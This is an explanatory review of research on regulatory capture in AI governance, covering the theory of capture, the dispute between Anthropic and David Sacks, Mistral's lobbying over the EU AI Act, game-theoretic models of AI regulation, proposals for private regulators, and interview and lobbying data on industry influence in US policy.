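# Academic research on regulatory capture in AI governance

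## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts the rules meant to govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars have looked for it in American regulation of industries from railways to medicines for more than seventy years. AI governance is the set of laws and institutions through which societies try to control how companies build and use AI. In this field, the idea of capture spread first as an accusation, and researchers have studied it in any detail only since about 2024. They have focused mostly on general-purpose AI, which means systems such as large language models that people can use for many tasks.

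On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a US law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The outline has five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next, and the government could block training or release. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models cannot.

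Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) described Anthropic as on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. Amodei had answered this charge in August by saying that many of the rules Anthropic favours exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models. An exempt start-up would pay nothing, so the burden on smaller developers depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Sacks objected to a cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing involved. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that at roughly a hundredth of the figure for leading models,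 low enough to reach developers well behind the frontier.

Sacks feared rules that would be too strict for Anthropic's rivals, but six weeks earlier critics had feared that rules Anthropic proposed would be too lax for the company itself. Politico had obtained a confidential draft of a bill Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. The draft would let the authorities block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates protested that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised a revision, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

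### Strict rules and lax rules

Sacks was using the term in its classic academic sense. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries as a rule obtain regulation for themselves, and that its design and operation mainly serve their interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends this thesis to AI. In Stigler's account, companies want the state's power to compel, which they cannot create themselves. The state can pay subsidies, keep newcomers out of a market, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money.

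The public far outnumbers the industry but rarely stops the trade, because each consumer has much less at stake than each incumbent (a company already established in the market). A licensing rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each incumbent while costing each consumer a few dollars a year. Few consumers will spend an afternoon reading about such a rule, let alone organise against it.

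Companies can also gain from fewer or weaker rules. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls it corrosive capture when firms weaken regulation below what the legislature intended or the public interest warrants. A company with this aim would press for exemptions, high thresholds, voluntary codes and understaffed enforcement. The same fact can therefore be evidence for one kind of capture and against the other. For example, an incumbent's support for strict licensing is a warning sign of capture on Stigler's theory, but mild evidence against corrosive capture.

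*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on expert interviews, offers a definition that covers both kinds. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying or shaping the information officials receive. Both conditions are necessary. It is not capture if a company lobbies and loses, or if it lobbies successfully for a rule that benefits the public. Nor is it capture if a legislature writes a bad law out of haste or ignorance, with no company involved.

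Neither charge against Anthropic so far describes capture under this definition. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, so there is no outcome to assess. Sacks and the safety advocates were both predicting what a law would do.

Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to the volume of studies they edited, distinguish weak capture from strong capture by how much damage it does. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation less useful to the public than it could have been, but it is still better than no regulation. Under strong capture, the regulation does net harm. For example, if a safety rule would have had a net benefit of 100 without industry pressure, capture is weak if that pressure reduces the benefit to 60 and strong if it reduces it to minus 20. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured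 and that strong capture is far less common.

The remedy depends on whether capture is weak or strong. Dickinson treats the risk of capture as one reason to pass few AI-specific laws and to rely on the general law of contract, fraud and injury. But repealing a weakly captured rule also removes the benefits it still provides, and an essay in ProMarket accordingly argues that an agency's capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory regime. Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot foresee a fast-moving technology well enough to write good rules for it, even when nobody is pressuring them, and the ProMarket argument does not answer this.

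### The standard of proof

Researchers have often been too quick to find capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that researchers have too often used good stories based on elegant models in place of rigorous evidence. Carpenter's chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, proposes a stricter test that requires anyone alleging capture to establish three things.

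The first is an account of the public interest, stated openly enough for others to contest it. Engstrom (2013) points out that the usual definition of capture presupposes such an account, and that the argument then depends on the difficult question of what policy would have been without the industry's influence. Defining the public interest is unusually hard for AI. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm, and a rule that serves one may well hinder another.

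To prove capture, a researcher must next show that policy shifted away from that public interest and towards what the industry wants. A match between the rule and the industry's wishes is not enough, because the two can coincide for innocent reasons. Officials may be representing constituents who work in the industry or giving reasonable weight to features of the firms, or the public and the companies may want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the US workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support would explain the standard's stability equally well.

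Last, the industry must have acted to produce the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. One of the most quoted documents in the field does not show this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, and predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Generations of writers have cited the letter as proof that the commission, the first national regulator, was captured. As Carpenter and Moss observe, it is direct evidence only of what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

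Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, proposes a lower standard of proof. He would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. This is more practical than requiring proof of causation, which may miss most influence because much of it happens in private. But the presumption requires enough decisions to show consistency. An agency with decades of rulings can meet that requirement, but there are so far few binding rules of any kind on general-purpose AI.

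A stricter test also offers some protection against self-interested accusations. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that organisations are more likely to call the process captured when they fail to get their way. Wei and colleagues suspect something similar in AI, where companies and investors have alleged capture in ways that appear to suit their own business. Such accusations may still be true, but the number of people making them is poor evidence of how much capture there is.

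### Mistral and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a law followed the lobbying, so there is an outcome to test. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, develops large language models and has released several for anyone to download. Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, was one of its early advisers and shareholders. His move is an example of the revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates.

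In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating text for the AI Act that put duties on every provider of a foundation model, the usual term then for the large models on which general-purpose AI is built. Mistral wanted the Act to regulate finished products rather than the models beneath them, and O campaigned publicly against the stricter approach. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that came close to Mistral's position. It proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without penalties, instead of detailed statutory duties.

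The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave Mistral only part of this. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, except for most open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold.

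The first difficulty in applying Carpenter's test here is that people can disagree about what the public interest is. Someone who puts safety first would use the Parliament's text as the benchmark, while the French government could answer that Europeans also have an interest in a home-grown rival to the American companies. Either account can be used in the test, as long as the person claiming capture says which one they are using.

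The direction of the policy shift depends on the starting point. The final Act is narrower than the Parliament's text of June 2023, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest models. But it is much stricter than the European Commission's original proposal of 2021, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The three governments' position moved most clearly towards Mistral's, but they did not get the code-of-conduct regime they asked for.

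Action and intent are easy to show because Mistral and O argued their case in the open. Causation is harder to show because France had industrial reasons to protect a promising national company, Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, to consider, and much larger American firms were also lobbying. O's former office suggests access, which is a possible mechanism of influence but does not establish that anything changed because of it. Drafts and meeting records showing that French officials altered their position after hearing from the company would be much stronger evidence. The public facts demonstrate industry influence and are consistent with weak capture, but do not prove it.

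### Why AI may be prone to capture

Scholars who worry about regulatory capture in AI usually begin with expertise. Most of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and agencies short of knowledge and staff turn to those companies for guidance, as Dickinson notes. The speed of AI development makes this dependence worse, because regulators have to guess where the technology is heading, and a rule that took years to write may describe systems nobody sells any more. Officials then need the companies' help again to revise it.

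Industry also has more resources for lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. AI itself may concentrate the money that funds this lobbying. In the August exchange that Kahn reported, Amodei accepted that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. By Stigler's reasoning, a few rich companies with similar interests can organise easily, while the people a poor rule would harm are scattered across the whole population.

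These are reasons to expect attempts at capture, and perhaps some successes, but they are weaker grounds for excluding companies from regulatory discussions. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and information about what is happening inside the firms. A government that refused to hear from developers would struggle to set a sensible compute threshold or to know which tests a model can cheat on. Even the embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline, who would check the companies from within, could do little without the access those companies give them.

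## Theoretical models: how companies and governments are expected to behave

There are still few binding rules on general-purpose AI to study, so some researchers reason from incentives. They specify what companies and governments want and what each can do, then work out what happens if everyone acts in their own interest. Such a model can explain why a company would prefer one rule to another, but it cannot prove that capture has occurred.

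*AI Regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. It describes a "local game" inside one country and a "global game" in which many countries and companies compete. The paper was circulated in December 2024 and published in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* in 2025.

### The local game

The government moves first and decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, the company chooses whether to comply or evade the rules. The regulator can tolerate evasion or enforce harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, the company decides whether to stay in the market or withdraw.

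In their summary of the article, Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. First, the government may never regulate, because the harms look small, enforcement would cost too much, or industry has captured the government. Second, companies may comply and adapt their products, which is most likely when evasion costs more than compliance or when companies fear tougher rules later. Third, evasion may be partial. Some companies comply, others do not, and the regulator lacks the skill or political will to close the loopholes, so non-compliant products stay on sale and compete with compliant ones. Fourth, companies may withdraw from the market, as Google did when it left China rather than accept its censorship laws.

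Whether a regulator enforces a rule, and whether a company complies, can depend on the cost of enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that complying would cost a company €30 million a year. Evading the rule would cost €5 million, plus a €60 million fine if the regulator enforces it. Enforcement would be worth €40 million to the public. If enforcement costs €20 million, the regulator gains by enforcing, and the company complies because evasion would cost it €65 million.

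Now suppose the company moves its data and engineers abroad, and enforcement then costs €50 million. The regulator would lose €10 million by enforcing, so it tolerates evasion. The company foresees this and evades, which costs it only €5 million. Raising the fine would change nothing unless the regulator counted the money as a gain.

Capture could produce the same result even if enforcement still cost €20 million. If officials close to the industry valued the benefits of enforcement at only €10 million, they too would tolerate evasion. An outsider would see the same unpunished breach in both cases. The company would have a strong motive to cultivate such officials, because their tolerance would save it €25 million a year.

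### The global game

Companies can serve many countries at once, and governments compete to attract them. Lancieri and colleagues expect this wider game to end in one of four ways:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion. This works well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from operating at a large scale.
- **International harmonisation.** Governments align their rules through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking, often with support from companies that want a single set of requirements.
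- **Unilateral imposition.** Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much. Apple did this when it switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate.
- **Global fragmentation.** Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems point this way.

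There is a tradeoff between two risks, regulatory arbitrage and regulatory fragmentation. In regulatory arbitrage, a company moves or arranges its business to fall under the laxer of two sets of rules. In regulatory fragmentation, countries' rules diverge in ways that force companies to adapt their products or leave markets. A company benefits from the difference between two countries' rules as long as it can serve the stricter country from the laxer one. If the stricter country closes that route, the difference becomes an expense. Governments can either tolerate arbitrage or stop it and risk losing products and investment.

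According to an essay in ProMarket, divergent rules hurt small firms most, and only large ones may be able to afford a presence everywhere. By Stigler's reasoning, an incumbent might therefore tolerate a patchwork of national rules because it also keeps out competitors.

Lancieri and colleagues give capture its largest role in the global game, where companies play countries off against one another. Companies can push regulators away from the public interest this way, as the authors believe Mistral partly did in the EU. Their main historical example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues write that these companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement.

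Ireland's enforcement record is mixed. In 2023 its regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the GDPR, but only after its European counterparts overruled its proposal to impose no fine. Capture would explain this reluctance, but so would legal caution or Ireland's interest in keeping large employers.

Merger control is their example of successful harmonisation. One country's refusal can block a large international merger, and governments considered this too damaging, so they brought their review rules closer together through bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. More recently, industrial policy has started to make those rules diverge again. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a merger is hard to complete everywhere except one country, whereas a developer can withhold a model from one market. Companies therefore need common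 rules less for AI than for mergers.

The model explains companies' bargaining power by their ability to threaten to evade rules or leave, but it mostly assumes capture rather than explaining it. No player lobbies, funds research or hires a former official, and nothing in the game determines when officials will give in. The model also has no measure of the public interest, so when a government relaxes its rules to attract AI companies, the model can't show whether the government was captured or decided that its citizens need the investment more than the protection.

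### The forecast and what followed

In their 2025 summary, Lancieri and colleagues forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which countries would insist on independence in the areas that mattered most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where they had something to gain. They thought a harmonised global regime was unlikely in the short to medium term, and also doubted that companies would adopt the EU's AI rules worldwide.

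Lancieri and colleagues drew their main evidence from the United States. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's safety and transparency measures. They saw this as a decisive turn towards the interests of the American AI industry and an invitation to companies to move to the country. They also pointed to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

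American policy then changed course. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, treats the result as licensing in practice.

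This fits the broad forecast, because the US government was asserting national control over a strategic technology, but not the expectation that America would regulate lightly. It is also hard to interpret as capture by the leading developers, since the government restricted the products of two of them. An informal licensing system could still favour incumbents if officials deal more readily with companies they already know, but showing this would require evidence about how they treat newcomers.

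Meanwhile the EU was moving towards laxer rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. The proposal would give the companies part of what they wanted, but the Commission had another reason for delay, since the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready.

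The Commission's proposal would narrow the gap with American policy of early 2025. This looks more like the outcome Lancieri and colleagues feared most, in which rules converge because companies have persuaded governments to demand less of them, than like fragmentation. Their forecast allows for both independence and selective cooperation, so few events could clearly refute it. It would be easier to test if it specified which rules would diverge and by when.

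### Rules that shift the burden downstream

A government that regulates AI must decide whom to regulate. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer invests, the specialist builds on the result, and the two share the revenue.

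In the simplest version, which appears in a 2025 preprint by Laufer and colleagues, safety is the only thing they invest in. Let s₀ be the level of safety when the developer hands the system over and s₁ the final level. If revenue equals the final level of safety and the two split it equally, their payoffs are:

- developer: ½s₁ − s₀²
- specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

The squared terms are each party's costs, which rise faster the more it invests. With no rule, each party adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. This brings the final level to 0.5.

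Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the market already reaches, and places the duty on the specialist alone. The developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist provides all the safety, stops at the legal minimum and barely breaks even. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer's payoff rises by almost a third.

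The table applies the same equations to four policies. The 0.49 floor and the pair of floors in the last row are examples from the preprint.

| Rule | Developer's investment (s₀) | Final safety (s₁) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
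| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues call the drop in safety "backfiring". It happens only when the floor is at or below the level the market would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. The effect is smaller if the parties can renegotiate their revenue shares after learning the rule. In simulations of 49,686 combinations of rules and shares under that condition, backfiring occurred only in a narrow range and did modest harm.

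Setting minimums for both parties can leave everyone better off. Each would gain if both invested more, but without a rule, neither can trust the other to do so. A law binds them both to invest more. The preprint suggests that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation, a more innocent motive than Stigler's theory would suggest.

Nobody in this model tries to influence the regulator, which sets the rules from outside, so this is not a study of capture. But the table suggests what a developer might lobby for. Safety is the same in the last two rows, but the developer earns 0.414 when the duty falls only on the specialist and 0.25 when both share it. A developer therefore has a financial reason to prefer rules on finished products to rules on models, as Mistral did over the AI Act. The public would not necessarily lose if developers got their preference. In this example,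 a weak floor on specialists reduces safety, while a strict one doubles it.

Laufer and colleagues cite California's Proposition 22 of 2020 as a real case with a similar structure. The measure guaranteed drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps modest benefits but classified them as contractors rather than employees. The platforms spent record sums on the campaign, which suggests that they preferred light obligations to the heavier duties of an employer. The comparison is loose because Proposition 22 concerned pay and benefits rather than product safety.

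The backfiring result depends on how the market works. Laufer and colleagues mostly study one developer and one specialist, but note that competition between developers could weaken the effect, because specialists would favour developers that had already invested in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead models a provider and customers that bargain over a fee, and finds that a safety requirement on downstream firms need not reduce anyone's investment and can increase the provider's. An overly strict rule, however, may drive the provider out of the market.

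### Safety as an argument for rules and against them

In the abstract of *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, which he describes as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He also explores the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause. According to a summary of the paper on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the danger comes from technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies, which captured rules could entrench. Surveys find that between 62% and 79% of the public support regulating AI, but by Metcalf's argument, that support does not protect the rules from capture if the process for writing them is badly designed.

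Metcalf also reviews several proposals for preventing capture and, according to the same summary, finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. Even if he is right, a weakly captured safety rule would be better than none.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry about nearly the opposite, that companies use safety technology to avoid binding rules. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between "mechanisms of avoidance", which make existing law easier to escape or harder to enforce, and "mechanisms of change", which influence future law.

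Federated learning can help companies avoid regulation. It trains a model on users' own devices, so the company never collects the underlying data in one place. This can protect privacy, but Google argued in its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act that such techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the Act's dataset requirements or to give regulators direct access to the datasets.

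Safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, can be a mechanism of change. Yew and Judge describe a circular argument in which companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but also describe the science of evaluation as too young for detailed legislation. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, Amodei commented on SB 1047, a California safety bill, and gave the science's immaturity as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early.

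However, both claims can be true, because a test may be good enough to prompt extra precautions but too unreliable to decide whether a product is legal. Amodei has since proposed compulsory testing, as one would expect if his objection was sincere, though Sacks sees a commercial motive in that proposal too. Yew and Judge show that companies have used safety technology to argue for lighter rules. They rarely show that the argument changed a law or left the public worse off, and they do not argue that the technologies fail to protect people.

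Metcalf's concern is closer to Stigler's theory, while Yew and Judge's is closer to corrosive capture. The two dangers can coexist. A law that required every developer to pass safety tests but let the largest companies design them could burden newcomers while requiring little of the companies that designed the tests.

### Private regulators as a safeguard

One proposed remedy is to give much of the detailed work to private regulators instead of government or the developers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards lack democratic legitimacy. They would have the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch between them.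 The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would audit their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

Their example is the risk that someone uses a leading model to help make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of such models must hire a licensed company to attack its model to look for weaknesses. A group of experts would license only testers whose methods gave high confidence that the model could resist such misuse. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) presents these markets as part of a wider legal infrastructure that would also include registers of frontier models and autonomous AI agents.

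Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which developers could seek certification from one of several private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which certifiers attract clients by asking less of them.

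Industry could capture these private regulators too. Yew and Judge compare third-party evaluators of AI to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to give high ratings. A private regulator whose clients can switch has a similar incentive to be lenient. The problem would be acute for frontier AI because there are few clients. If six developers split their business evenly among three regulators, each regulator could lose half its income by offending one client.

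Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators must face a real threat of losing their licences, and that there must be enough business to support several of them. They accept that governments would need the expertise to judge the regulators' results. Governments would need less expertise than if they wrote every technical rule themselves, but Hadfield and Clark made the proposal because that expertise is scarce. Judging results is also much easier in some fields than in others. An agency can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. To compare testers of biological risks, it would have to rely on experts' opinions of the testers' methods rather than wait for an attack to show which tester was too lenient, and many of those experts will have worked for the developers.

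Ball's scheme has a different weakness. Because participation is voluntary, developers can stay out if the standard is too demanding, which puts pressure on the government to lower it. If the standard fell far enough, companies would keep their protection from lawsuits while doing little more for safety than before. People harmed by misuse of a model could then be worse off than with no scheme.

*Regulatory Markets* also comes from people with ties to the industry it would regulate. When Hadfield and Clark (2023) published an earlier version, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, as he still did in 2026. These ties are a small example of the dependence on industry expertise that the proposal is meant to reduce. They do not make the proposal wrong, and experience inside the companies may have improved it.

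## Interviews: how AI companies influence US policy and what might limit it

Theoretical models can suggest what a company would want from a government, but not how the company would try to get it. Much lobbying happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI policy about what they knew of it. The study focused on general-purpose AI and the United States.

### Whom they asked, and how

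Kevin Wei, the lead author, conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff and five with academics and other researchers. The other ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part.

The researchers sought people with a range of views, but found some through their own contacts, so the sample was not random. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. This excluded the most obviously self-interested answers, but it also excluded people at start-ups that build such models, which are among the companies most likely to complain about rules that protect larger rivals.

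The interviews were semi-structured, so Wei asked everyone the same main questions but could follow up on their answers. He began with the goals of regulation and what companies wanted from it. He then showed interviewees a table of mechanisms through which industry influences policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. Such a table can remind people of mechanisms they might forget, but it can also suggest answers. Wei and colleagues added examples and mechanisms to the table as the interviews went on, so later interviewees saw a slightly different version from earlier ones.

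Two authors independently sorted the interviewees' statements into categories, and the other two settled disagreements. The authors describe agreement as very high but give no statistic for it.

### What the interviewees feared

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and rules that put duties on the businesses that deploy an AI model but not on its developer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, developers have a financial reason to want rules of this last kind.

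Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, the danger that Stigler's theory emphasises. An executive at a US think tank said that companies were not yet trying this because they still had to commercialise their products successfully. That explanation is now out of date. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company still makes a loss, but it now has a large business that rules could shield from competition.

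An economist at a US think tank gave a different reason, that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This reason has held up better over time. A newcomer that can raise enough money to train a frontier model can probably also pay for lawyers and safety tests. But the argument does not apply to companies that build smaller models or adapt existing ones.

A former congressional staffer said a large company could burden its rivals at little extra cost to itself by asking the government to make the company's existing practices compulsory. Its competitors would then have to catch up. Other interviewees thought some companies supported regulation out of sincere concern for public safety.

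Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. In early 2024 there was little regulation to capture, because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The EU's duties on these models have since taken effect, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, so interviewees might answer differently today.

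No interviewee thought that companies were seeking to capture the structure of regulation, such as which level of government makes the rules. Wei and colleagues give the example of poor federal rules that override state ones. Federal override has since become a central aim of Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political spending network. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. A national rulebook could also benefit the public by sparing companies 50 sets of requirements. Whether it amounted to capture would depend on how well it protected people compared with the state laws it replaced.

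### The channels they named most often

The study covers 15 mechanisms, six of which came up in at least seven interviews.

**Agenda-setting (15 interviews)** means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or that safety hinders innovation. They also publish their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which officials may then treat as the starting point for a law. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where an outsider expects to lose.

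The category's high count is unsurprising because almost any argument a company makes to an official could fall under it, including a correct one. Many officials also worry about China without prompting, so an official who repeats a company's argument about China may have believed it already.

**Advocacy (13)** covers direct contact such as private meetings, briefings and dinners. An expert at a technical research organisation said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. The same expert thought the impression of industry consensus influenced governments more than anything else. Trade associations can create that impression, even if a few large members decide what the association says.

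**Academic capture (10)** is industry influence on researchers that in turn affects policy. Universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, so academics often depend on companies for it and may choose research questions that suit those companies. Companies can also fund professorships or offer advisory posts to academics who already agree with them, which makes those views more prominent without changing anyone's mind.

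An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of people at a conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many of them had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind. A large percentage had. The story suggests that ties to industry are common but do not always silence criticism.

**Information management (9)** means withholding or selectively releasing facts that policymakers need. One interviewee cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models. Another described companies claiming to have no information about their data suppliers' labour practices. Companies also keep secrets from competitors, so withholding information does not by itself show that a company intends to mislead regulators, but regulators lack the information either way.

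**Status (7)** is a form of cultural capture, which is influence through shared identity, personal relationships or the high standing of industry figures. An EU think tank employee thought some politicians echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Executives who oppose regulation also use technical status against their critics by suggesting that only people who build AI understand its risks.

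**Media capture (7)** includes paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news organisations. The two congressional interviewees doubted how far this went, since some outlets are strongly hostile to technology companies.

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, or submitting more material than officials can assess.

### Money since 2024

Donations and gifts came up as an important way to influence policy in only four interviews. One interviewee pointed to a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Another expected donations to matter more in future.

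Super PACs linked to AI spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 election cycle, Stan reports. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each to one network, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

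AI groups won few visible victories with their election spending. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

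Election results may understate the effect of this spending. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent to defeat Bores might drop an AI bill without leaving any record of the reason.

Spending on lobbying has risen as well:

- Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).
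- OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.
- Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. That total covers all the issues on which Meta lobbies.
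- Six AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

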